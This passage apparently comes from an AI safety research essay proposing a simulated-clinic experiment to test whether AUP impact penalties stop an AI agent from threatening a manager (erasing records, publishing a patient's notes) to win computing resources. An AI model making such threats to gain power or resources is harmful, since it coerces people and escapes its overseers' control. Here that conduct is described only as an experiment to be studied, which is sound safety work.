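The calculations apply more directly if a designer adds the penalty when the AI chooses an action. Overman and Bayati did this in the text games, where the language model produced scores and a separate rule subtracted the penalty and chose the action. The rule worked the same way whatever goals the model had learned, although it still relied on the model's scores.

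### A test that would decide the matter

The missing experiment would give the AI someone to threaten. Researchers could simulate a small clinic whose manager gives in to a threat if they think punishment is likely enough, but sometimes reports the AI instead. If the manager followed a known rule, the researchers could calculate the AI's true abilities and compare them with the AI's own estimates. The AI would always have both an honest way to finish its job and a threat that would work.

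Four features would vary independently, for 16 versions of the clinic. The penalties below come from the earlier clinic cases, each with its own assumptions:

| Feature | Version with the larger penalty | Version with the smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | new: 0.134 | already held: 0.0027 |
| Concession | permanent server: 0.201 | one night of computing time: 0.0134 |
| Growth | one demand: 0.201 | ten small demands: 0.178 |
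| Threatened harm | erasing records the AI also uses: 0.040 | publishing a patient's notes: 0 |

Testing a perfect planner would only confirm the arithmetic, so researchers would learn more from agents that have to estimate their own abilities, as in SafeLife, and from language models with the penalty added when they choose an action. They should compare an agent with no penalty, one agent for each of AUP's one-step, waiting and increase-only versions, and one with a penalty for reducing people's options. For each penalty, they should gradually lower the weight from a high starting value and record the weights at which the agent first works honestly and first makes a threat.

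A language model could play the manager in a more realistic version. The researchers would first have to check that the model gave in and called for help about as often as people do.

The strongest evidence for Turner's position would be an AUP agent that, at some penalty weight, still did its honest work but made almost no threats, even when it already had leverage and its demands were small. If the agent avoided threats only when the leverage was new and the concession large, that would support the narrower claim that AUP discourages large grabs for power.

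On the opposing view, a small threat can be the route with the lowest penalty. If so, as the penalty's weight is reduced, the agent should start making threats before it starts working honestly. The clearest evidence for this view would be an agent that threatened the manager more often with the penalty than without it. The versions with ten small demands would also show whether the manager stopped reporting the AI when each demand seemed minor.

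The critics who want to protect people's options would expect AUP to deter threats against the shared records better than threats against the patient's privacy. Their own penalty, on people's lost options, would have to deter both while leaving the agent willing to work. To check that this penalty was responding to coercion, the researchers could add an honest trade for the same computing time. AUP should penalize the trade and the threat about equally, while the critics' penalty should allow the trade.
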